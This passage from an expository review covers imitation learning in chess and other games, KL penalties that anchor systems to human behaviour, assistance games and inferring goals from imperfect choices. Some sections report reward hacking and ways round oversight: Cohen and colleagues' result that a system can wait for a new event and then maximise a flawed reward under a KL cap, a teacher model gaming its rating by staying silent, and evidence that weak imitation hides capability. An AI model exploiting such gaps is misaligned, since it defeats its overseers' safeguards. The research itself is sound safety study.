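A widespread misconception can be rare in the training data if the people who hold it seldom write about the subject. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each scores 60% on an even mix of questions. If each writes 90% of the text about their own field, a copy that samples at a temperature of 1 will be right 84% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3$). The copy beats both of them without any voting because most of the text on each subject comes from the expert in it.

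Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection and distinguish it from skill denoising, the removal of scattered errors. They tested both by training a small language model, GPT-2, to complete facts about fictional people and places, using text written by simulated experts. In the denoising test, 100 experts each had about 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest, and the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. In the selection test, the model was almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

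Chess data are less suited to skill selection than written text, because players have to move even in unfamiliar positions, while writers can avoid subjects they don't know.

The model could also combine facts that no single expert had put together. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another which river runs through that town. On such questions, a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names appear together. It scored over 60% when allowed to write out the intermediate fact. This goes further than voting, since the answer appears nowhere in the data. Still, the data contain every fact needed to work it out, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

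### What a model retains when it plays like a beginner

ChessFormer became stronger than the players it copied when researchers changed how it chose among the moves it had learned. Maia-2 also varies in strength, with a rating setting that lets it play the same position as a beginner or an expert. When it blunders at a low setting, its internal state may lack the information needed for a better move, or the information may be there but have too little influence on the move. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two explanations in *Playing Dumb*.

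The researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all eleven rating settings. They kept the 1,147,280 positions where it blundered at the lowest setting, switched to Stockfish's best move at a higher setting, and never switched back. They also defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces, or whether a piece has more attackers than defenders. For each concept and setting, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal state whether the concept is present.

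The probes were correct about 96% of the time at every setting, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% on internal states from the lowest. Maia-2 therefore represents these features of the board almost equally well whether it is playing like a beginner or an expert. This is less surprising because the part of the network that first processes the board does not receive the rating, and all the concepts concern the current position, not what might happen several moves later.

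The researchers then tested whether the same internal states could support better moves. They retrained only the network's output layer, which turns the internal state into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, using the best move as the target at every rating setting. On positions not used in training, best-move accuracy in the lowest band, below 1200, rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Output layers trained only on internal states from the highest setting did nearly as well, at 80.0%, so the improvement did not depend on training on the low-rated states.

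In another test, the researchers amplified internal features associated with each concept without changing the output layer. Accuracy in the lowest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

The 82.8% figure does not measure general playing strength, because the researchers selected positions in which Maia-2 already found the best move at its highest setting and used those moves as the training targets. The experiment could therefore recover only moves that the network could already produce. Some of the gain may also have come from a hint in the choice of training positions. An output layer trained only on positions where a particular piece is in danger can learn to protect that piece, which is easier than working out what matters in an unfamiliar position. On positions involving other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original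 layer in every band except the lowest. Jiao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the retraining brought out knowledge of specific concepts, but the result is also consistent with a hint.

Stronger play may also require extra computation. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) disabled Maia-3's attention heads, the components that relate different squares to each other, one at a time. As he raised the rating setting from 700 to 2500, the heads that most affected the choice of move lay deeper in the network. For knight forks, where a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the effect of two late heads grew four- to eightfold, while that of one early head stayed about the same. Maia-3 is a different network, and Litman did not test the concepts from *Playing Dumb*. Still, his result suggests that a network set to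 play like a beginner may keep track of simple facts about the board but make less use of the computations that exploit them.

Maia-2's hidden ability shows that a model's performance while imitating a weak person is poor evidence of what the model can do. Jiao and colleagues draw this lesson for tests of AI capabilities, but note that they have not shown that language models work the same way. The result also does not show that copying beginners alone would produce an expert, because Maia-2 also learned from strong players' games, unlike the ChessFormer trained on players rated up to 1000.

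### Going beyond the best play in the data

If nobody in the data ever plays a certain kind of move, copying gives the model no particular reason to find it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) says that ordinary training on demonstrations has "no direct mechanism" for discovering such behaviour. It adds that the demonstrations can also be answers found by a search program or selected by a reward, in which case the search or the reward supplies the new information.

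Methods described as imitation that far exceed their demonstrators usually have a source of information besides the demonstrations. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), the learner also played the games itself and explored beyond what the demonstrator had done. It averaged 5.33 times the demonstrator's score across six Atari games, compared with 0.37 times for a baseline imitation method. Its results ranged from 1.13 times the demonstrator's score in one game to 11.3 times in another.

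In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026), people operating robots by remote control succeeded at most 10% of the time at tasks such as carrying a plate of loose tomatoes, but they could say why they failed, for example because the plate tilted too far. An AI coding agent used this knowledge to write software that adjusted the operators' commands to avoid such failures, and revised it after studying recordings of their attempts. With the software, the operators succeeded 70% to 90% of the time. Robots trained on the resulting data, with the same software still running, succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. They outperformed the unaided operators, but the demonstrations they copied were already better than what the operators could do alone.

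For similar reasons, the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect human data to matter less. They argue that the knowledge obtainable from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit", and that AI systems should learn from their own experience instead (Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*).

Imitation could still produce a superhuman system in a narrow sense, since a copy of the world's best players without their individual mistakes might beat every one of them. But this gain had already disappeared in the ChessFormer trained on players rated up to 1500, and if lack of variety was the reason, copying the best players may add little. People are also most likely to make the same mistake on the hardest problems, because they all lack the same idea. Lowering the temperature would then make the system repeat that mistake more reliably,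 and the recorded choices would contain no evidence that it was a mistake.

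## Keeping a stronger system close to human behaviour, or fitted to a human partner

Copying people cannot take a system far beyond the best play in its data. A system that searches ahead or learns from results can go further, but people may be unable to follow its moves, or unwilling to accept them. Researchers have tried two ways of using a human model to prevent this. One penalises the system for departing from human behaviour. The other trains the system with the human model as a simulated partner, so that it learns to do well alongside somebody weaker. Both have worked in games whose goal everyone knows, but the penalty gives much less protection when the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

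### How an anchor changes decisions

Suppose people take action $a$ with probability $\tau(a)$, and $Q(a)$ is the value the system expects from that action. The system chooses its own policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the system's policy departs from the human one. It is zero when the two are identical and infinite if the system ever does something that people never do. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the price of departing. The best policy is then

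$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this formula for language models. It treats the original model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

For example, suppose people choose between their usual move, worth 0, and a better one, worth 1. They play the usual move 80% of the time and the better one 20%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the better move has a weight of $0.2 \times e^{2}$, or about 1.48, against 0.8 for the usual move, so the system plays the better move 65% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, the better move's weight is about 0.33, and the system plays it 29% of the time.

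Each additional $\lambda$ of value multiplies a move's odds by about 2.7, so a large enough value can make almost any move likely, even one that people rarely play. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a move that one person in a thousand would play gets a probability of about 96% if it is worth 1 more than the alternatives.

### Playing better while staying human-like

AlphaZero's tree search already works roughly like this. The network's move probabilities steer the search towards some continuations, and a setting controls how strongly. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used Maia as the network, so the search favoured moves that people play. The formula above describes such a search only approximately, because the search measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the human policy to the system's.

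With 50 simulated continuations per move and the best setting, search raised move-matching accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated 1900, but only from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1100. In Go, with a network trained on professional games, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia's predictions much worse, but they had used a standard engine's settings. Search also lowers accuracy when the pull towards human moves is too weak. With the weakest pull that Jacob and colleagues tried, accuracy for players rated 1100 fell to 47.4%.

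Search also made the models much stronger. With search, they won more than 85% of games against the same network without it, a lead of about 300 Elo points. With some search settings, they won more than 90% and still predicted human moves better than the network alone. The opponent was a network that imitates human play, so these results do not show a 300-point lead over people.

Adding search can make a system both stronger and more human-like, because strong human players also look ahead. According to Jacob and colleagues, the Maia network trained on 1900-rated players plays clearly below their level at all but the fastest time controls, and a little search makes up for some of the missing calculation. Strength and human-likeness cannot rise together indefinitely, because once a system is better than every human, it has to improve largely through moves that people would seldom choose, which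 the anchor to human play penalises.

In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, a system has another reason to play like a human, because it has to cooperate with others who do. Jacob and colleagues extended the penalty to games with simultaneous moves and tested it on a version of Diplomacy without messages between players. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their program predicted people's orders as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored slightly higher than search without a penalty and predicted people slightly better. In a mixed pool of eight programs it averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best search without a penalty. That gap is only about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence that the penalty helped the program win but better evidence that it did no harm.

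### Allie against people, and Matilda's use of an engine

These tests pitted programs against each other. To test Allie against people, Zhang and colleagues had Maia and several versions of Allie play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They wanted Allie to be an even match for every opponent, from beginner to expert. Allie's search relies on its predictions of human moves and of who will win, which it learned from human games alone. One version searched the same amount in every position. Another searched the same amount on average, but more in positions where it predicted that a person would think for longer.

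| Version of Allie | Average gap between its strength and its opponents' (Elo) | Performance against 2500-rated players (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 2136 |
| Equal search on every move | 80 | 2318 |
| More search where people think longer | 49 | 2528 |

Search barely changed Allie's move-matching accuracy, so the extra strength cost nothing in human-likeness by this measure.

One player praised Allie for making "human mistakes" instead of the absurd ones a weakened engine makes. Others complained about blunders late in the game and long pauses in positions with only one reasonable move. All knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their answers. A 2500-rated player is in the top 0.4% on Lichess but far from the best in the world, so Allie's success does not show that a superhuman system would stay human-like.

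Matilda uses a superhuman engine only to predict people better, by correcting Maia-3's predictions with Stockfish's evaluations. Carlson found similar gains when he replaced Stockfish with Leela, except above 3000, where Stockfish helped more. In Go, engine evaluations improved predictions of professionals but not of amateurs. The improvement was about as large for professional games from 2014–15 as for those from 2025, so it does not come simply from players memorising engine moves.

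For players rated above 2800, Matilda's predictions were much better than Maia-3's when the player chose Stockfish's top move, but slightly worse otherwise. Engine evaluations therefore help to predict strong players' correct moves but hardly help to predict their mistakes. Carlson measured only prediction, so his results do not show how well Matilda would play.

### Staying close to an imitation of people

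In chess, winning is the goal, so a high value is desirable if the evaluation is accurate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, instead consider systems whose reward is slightly wrong, so that earning nearly the maximum would probably involve doing something harmful. Developers of language models use a KL penalty partly to prevent this. Cohen and colleagues object that the penalty keeps the system close to an imitation of people rather than to people themselves.

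Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.5%. A system that takes that action 0.5% of the time can have zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. Training penalises the imitator heavily for ruling out something people do, but only slightly for leaving a little probability on something they never do.

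The main theorem applies this to new situations. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data has an amended version in which people behave as before until some event first happens, then maximise the reward. Until the event happens, both versions make the same predictions, so no data can count against the amended one. If the amendment takes $n$ bits to write, the amended version keeps at least $2^{-n}$ of the original's weight. A system that waits for the event and then maximises the reward therefore incurs at most about $n$ bits of divergence in total, however long it continues.

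The clause is short when the event and the reward are both simple to describe. More data barely helps. Simple events stop being new once they have happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

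They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model that was then close to the state of the art. They trained it to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original model played the student. The reward was a third model's rating of how positive the student's replies sounded. A hard cap limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

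The teacher learned to say nothing, because its silence tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the cap, but after that the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent used up very little more. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching as better than that of the 20-nat version 89% of the time, and better than that of the 10-nat version 85% of the time.

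A cap of 10 nats lets a system always do something that the imitator would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the cap, silence was at least as common as before. A system's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per word is small.

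The experiment supports the mechanism but not the whole theorem. It involved only a few training runs, and silence, though rude, isn't dangerous. The theorem's imitator is also impossible to build, so a defender of KL penalties could argue that real networks may give much less weight to hypotheses like "normal until something new happens". This may be true, but nobody can check it using only situations like those in the training data.

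Chess gives a small example of an imitator becoming unreliable where it lacks data. Maia-3's training data included few games above 2600. When Carlson kept one middlegame position fixed and raised the players' ratings from 2400 to 3200, the probability of Maia-3's top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27. He says the training data cannot support a change that large. An anchor set to a rating that high would pull the system towards a guess.

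Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator rather than replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure. They prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even when the human model is perfect. Their "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the system uses the remainder to ask a person for help. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person.

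Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, even approximately. A system anchored to it would sometimes have to stop and ask, and it would perform below its potential. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance at best.

### Training with a simulated partner

A system that works alongside people may not need to act like them, provided it knows what they are likely to do. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves did very well with those copies. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with that model, because they had learned routines that depended on their partner playing the same way.

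The same pattern also appeared with real people, but it was weaker. When Carroll and colleagues used a planning algorithm instead of a trained agent, modelling the partner helped only if the planner had the exact human model that was acting as its partner. The benefit therefore depends on how well the model matches the person.

Later agents did better in the same game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a user study in one kitchen layout where people scored higher with an agent called CoMeDi than with an expert human partner. CoMeDi was the only agent in the study to achieve this, and the result was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.045$).

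*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) moved the question to chess, where the stronger partner could be superhuman. Each side paired a strong "senior" program with a weak "junior". In one format, tag team, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it, and the two cannot consult. In the other, hand and brain, the senior names a type of piece and the junior chooses a move with it. The juniors were Maia networks trained on games by 1100-rated players. The opposing senior was a version of Leela rated about 3050.

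They built three seniors to work with Maia. Tree is Maia with search added, so it plans as if everyone will play like Maia. Expector predicts the next two moves for everyone who might make them, then picks the option with the best average chance of winning according to Leela. Attuned is Leela trained further on 10,000 games of the team format.

| Senior | Score in tag team against Leela and its junior | Score in ordinary chess against Leela |
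|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 0.0% |

All three beat Leela's team despite being much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess. In hand and brain they scored between 55% and 60%, and Tree scored highest. Teams with Maia as the senior lost badly in both formats, so weakness alone does not explain these wins.

In the tag-team games, Expector's own moves gave away slightly more winning chances than Leela's, an average of 1.37 percentage points per move compared with 1.16. But Expector's junior gave away 3.37 points per move, while Leela's junior gave away 4.21. Part of that difference came from Expector tricking the opposing junior into mistakes. A version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its own junior scored 57.0%. Expector's 66.5% score therefore overstates how much it helps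 its partner. These results also show that a model of a player's mistakes is as useful for exploiting that player as for helping them.

The advantage shrank when the partner differed from the model used for planning. Hamade and colleagues tested Expector with models of 23 individual Lichess players as juniors, while it planned with the general Maia network nearest each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. Tree, designed for an 1100-rated junior, scored only 41.5% with a 1900-rated one, possibly because traps that work on beginners are bad moves against better players.

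Expector also lost, scoring 44%, when the junior was a weakened Stockfish about as strong as the 1100-rated Maia. An Expector designed for that junior scored 55%. The two juniors made different mistakes, so knowing the partner's strength was not enough. Using a sufficiently wrong human model was worse than ignoring the partner, as Leela does. Even the individual players in these tests were neural networks, and Hamade and colleagues leave experiments with people to future work.

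### When only the person knows the goal

Chess teammates all want to win, but a cook in Overcooked may have preferences that aren't reflected in the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained on the game's official reward added onions to the person's soup anyway, which made it worth nothing. The agent could coordinate with different styles of play, but it had never trained with a partner whose preferences differed from the official reward.

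An assistance game makes this uncertainty part of the problem. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does. Because its reward depends on the real goal and not on the person's approval, the assistant gains nothing by merely appearing helpful.

Earlier studies of assistance games used around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a version in Minecraft, a game of placing and breaking blocks, with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person sees a blueprint of a house, but the assistant does not. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them adds a point, and each incorrect one subtracts a point.

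The assistant needs a model of how people build, and the researchers compared eight. They had only 18 recorded building sessions by five people, and an experienced human assistant helped in half of the sessions. Three kinds of model illustrate the choice. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

| Model of the person | Cross-entropy, building alone | Share of house finished after 10 minutes |
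|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, trained to build efficiently | 6.85 | 100% |
| Pure imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with anchored search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | n/a | 80% |

The efficient builder was far too good to resemble a person. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated until it built much more slowly than people do. The third model uses the method of Jacob and colleagues, which searches for ways to reach the goal while staying close to imitated behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues chose it because it came close to people on both measures and produced assistants that also worked well with the other human models. Methods that keep a system's play close to human behaviour can thus also provide the simulated human for training another system.

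AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero's network to also predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. Its search uses both predictions to find helpful actions. In simulation, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the human model had to place or break from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate the experienced human helper reduced the number only to 241.

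The researchers then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero. It could learn from corrections, and when a participant removed one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others itself.

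The AssistanceZero result is the best evidence here that training with a human model can produce something real people find useful, and the assistant had to work out what they wanted. But AssistanceZero was less helpful than a human expert, and the superhuman programs in the chess teams never played with a person. These studies don't show whether the method still works when a real person's partner is far better than any human.

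The assistant's uncertainty about the goal in Minecraft was also limited. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. Each participant had one fixed goal and could see it exactly, and a program could count every correct block. For an assistant based on a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the blueprint with a written task and having a second language model judge whether the assistant has completed it. Any mistake in the task description or the second model's judgment would become part of the goal the assistant pursues.

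An assistant in ordinary life would also meet people whose goals are unlike any in its training, or who have not yet decided what they want. If a builder leaves a hole in a wall, an assistant that has only seen houses without windows would probably fill it in. A better assistant would consider that the hole might be deliberate.

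## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

Reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, means working out a person's goal from their behaviour. An AI assistant would need it to tell, for example, whether a hole in a wall someone is building is a window or a mistake. A superhuman system could gain a lot from reward inference, because it could then pursue the person's goal by better means than the person would. But behaviour alone never shows which choices were mistakes, so researchers have to add assumptions about how people err. Those assumptions have worked in small simulations, but they are much harder to justify for a system far more capable than the person.

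### Why better prediction is not enough

Christiano considers an easier version of the problem, in which the system has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, so it can predict the person perfectly. He argues that even then, nobody knows how to get from the table to a rough description of what the person wants. He thinks current methods work only in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that these methods would work for running a company or designing a city.

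A model of a chess player who overlooks threats and a model of one who enjoys losing pieces can make identical predictions, so the usual method in machine learning, choosing the model that predicts better, does not help to decide between them. The choice does not matter if a system only copies the player, but it does if the system is meant to play better on the player's behalf.

Choosing the model that best predicts behaviour can favour the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could predict every day correctly, but a small mistake about how the work leads to that goal could lower its accuracy below 99%. One objection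 is that the details of the work would reveal its purpose. They reply that such expectations have failed before, because language models without grammatical structure had predicted text better than models built around it.

In another simulation, a procrastinator called Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. One model assumed that she planned rationally apart from some noise. After six days it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, since a rational person would do it immediately or never. When she finally did the work, the model attributed all her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. Another model allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

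### Boltzmann rationality

The most common way to allow for mistakes is to assume Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta R(b)}}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the reward, a number for how much the person wants the result of action $a$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose actions with higher reward. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at a very high $\beta$ they almost always take the best option. In tasks with several steps, researchers replace $R(a)$ with the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$. The formula describes random errors, which are less likely the more reward they lose.

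Suppose someone picks A over B 88% of the time. With two options, the formula gives

$$\beta\,[R(A) - R(B)] = \ln\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2$$

The choices reveal only this product, and very different people could have produced it.

| $\beta$ | $R(A) - R(B)$ | Description of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Mildly prefers A and chooses fairly reliably |
| 0.5 | 4 | Strongly prefers A but chooses carelessly |
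| −2 | −1 | Prefers B but usually picks what they want less |

Observing the same choice a thousand more times would measure the 88% more precisely but wouldn't rule out any row. If the person is equally reliable in every choice, confusing a $\beta$ of 2 with a $\beta$ of 0.5 is harmless, because it multiplies every reward by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. But if they choose lunch carelessly and holidays carefully, the system would misjudge how much lunch they would give up for a better holiday.

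A negative $\beta$ reverses the goal, and most methods assume $\beta$ is positive. This is usually sensible, but not for every choice. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model with a positive $\beta$ would predict this person's behaviour well, but it would lead us to infer that they want to keep smoking.

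### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity is completely general. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and biases. The person's policy is $\pi = p(R)$. The observer tries to recover $R$ from complete knowledge of $\pi$, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up.

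The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. The one-line proof is to let $p$ ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$. More data cannot help, because the observer already knows everything about the person's behaviour. The system's regret is the difference between the most reward it could have earned and the reward it earns. Whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half the largest regret possible.

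An explanation in which the planner ignores its input seems contrived, and scientists usually reject such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The table applies their argument to a chess player who plays fairly well.

| Explanation of the player's moves | What a system pursuing that goal would do |
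|---|---|
| Wants nothing and makes these moves regardless | Anything at all |
| Wants to make exactly these moves, and always succeeds | Copy the player |
| Wants to avoid exactly these moves, and always fails | Make any other move |
| Wants to win, but has certain weaknesses | Try to win |
| Wants to lose, but plans as if wanting to win | Try to lose |

Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the player's moves, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces those moves. Adding a few lines of code to that program gives any of the first three explanations, so all three are close to the minimum length.

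The explanation that the player wants to win but has weaknesses is probably longer, because it must also specify what counts as a weakness and how large each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour does not settle these details. For example, people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and the order of questions affects how people describe their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their argument a conjecture.

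The last row does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward and adding an instruction to the planner to reverse it back takes very little code, so a goal and its opposite are about equally simple. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but they would need to know that explanation first.

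### Assumptions that narrow the answer

People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree about them, even though the theorem applies to people too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These normative assumptions, as they call them, concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. Even a weak one can rule out many explanations. For example, if people are generally better at achieving their goals than at defeating them, it is no longer plausible that the chess player wants to lose.

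Such an assumption makes other kinds of evidence useful. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's confident bet. She may want his money and have worked out that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Knowing whether she had thought about the odds or about Bob's manner would help to decide between these explanations. So would another game with Bob's cards face up, where Alice would call with the better hand if she wanted money and with the worse one if she wanted to flatter him.

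The system could also ask her. The theorem would still apply, because how she would answer any question is part of her behaviour, and someone who wanted to mislead the system could give the same answers. But if the system can assume that people usually answer sincerely and know what they want, it may learn more from one good question than from a thousand hands of poker. That assumption is weakest where people have no settled view. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

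Human writing may be another source of shared assumptions, since the language models that Liu, Geng and colleagues tested interpreted people's choices much as human participants did. But a system that learned its assumptions from human writing would also overestimate how rational people are, as humans do.

### Adding particular biases to the model

Evans and colleagues added two known departures from rationality to the planner. People can have false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed restaurant is open. They can also discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose a delay of $d$ days divides a reward's value by $1 + d$ for some person. They prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. This person will plan to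 wait for the larger sum, then change their mind when the smaller one becomes available.

The researchers simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Some did not foresee that they would give in to temptation, while others took a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. The algorithm inferred a person's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together by working out how well each combination explained their routes.

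In one test, the simulated person ate at a doughnut chain twice and at a vegetarian café once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, since temptation could explain the doughnuts. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. A 59% probability is too low to settle which the person prefers, but it would be a reason for a system that can ask questions to ask them.

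Evans and colleagues also showed similar routes to 120 people, who had already seen the walker choose the café twice. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. This is evidence that the algorithm's assumptions resemble those people make about each other. The experiment could not test whether the assumptions are correct, because the fictional walker had no real preferences to check them against.

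### Learning the biases from data

Researchers cannot list every human bias in advance, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from behaviour how a person plans. They simulated twelve kinds of people collecting rewards on 14-by-14 grids. One kind planned optimally, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network predicted each person's moves from the grid's layout and a guess at the rewards. Training adjusted the network, the guessed rewards or both until the predictions matched the moves.

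To get around the theorem, the researchers assumed that each person plans in the same way on every grid. In one version, they also assumed that they knew the rewards on 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. In the other, they knew none of the rewards but assumed that people were close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner. The score is the reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

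| Assumption about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 67.0% |
| Is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Has unknown biases, with rewards known on some grids | 89.5% |
| Has unknown biases but is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Has unknown biases, with neither further assumption | 2.6% |

The method in the last row was the best at predicting what people would do, including short-sighted and overconfident people. On new layouts, it predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that assumed people were close to optimal. But it recovered almost nothing of what any of these people wanted, which makes it the clearest experimental example of predicting people well without inferring their goals.

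The neural network used to learn the biases could only approximate planning, which lowered its score. For an optimal person, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, but their own averages are more favourable to learning. The exact algorithm averaged only 71.9% across the twelve kinds of people, because its score fell to 8.7% when an otherwise optimal person made random errors.

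Better networks could reduce this drawback, but the method would still need examples of people pursuing known goals. Laidlaw and colleagues had such examples in Minecraft because they knew the blueprints. Their assistant's success with new houses is good evidence that known goals can supply the missing assumption when the new goals are of the same kind.

It is less clear that this would work for a superhuman system, which would have to learn how people err on tasks whose goals people can state exactly, then apply that to tasks whose goals they cannot. Shah and colleagues say that assuming people plan in the same way across tasks is a strong assumption even for ordinary tasks, since people use different rules of thumb for different problems.

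### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

A perfectly rational person who prefers A to B will choose A every time, however slight the preference. A Boltzmann-rational person will choose A more often the more they prefer it, so an observer who knows their $\beta$ can infer the strength of the preference from how often they mistakenly choose B. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in some cases an observer can learn nothing about a person's goal from rational behaviour but can identify it exactly from Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

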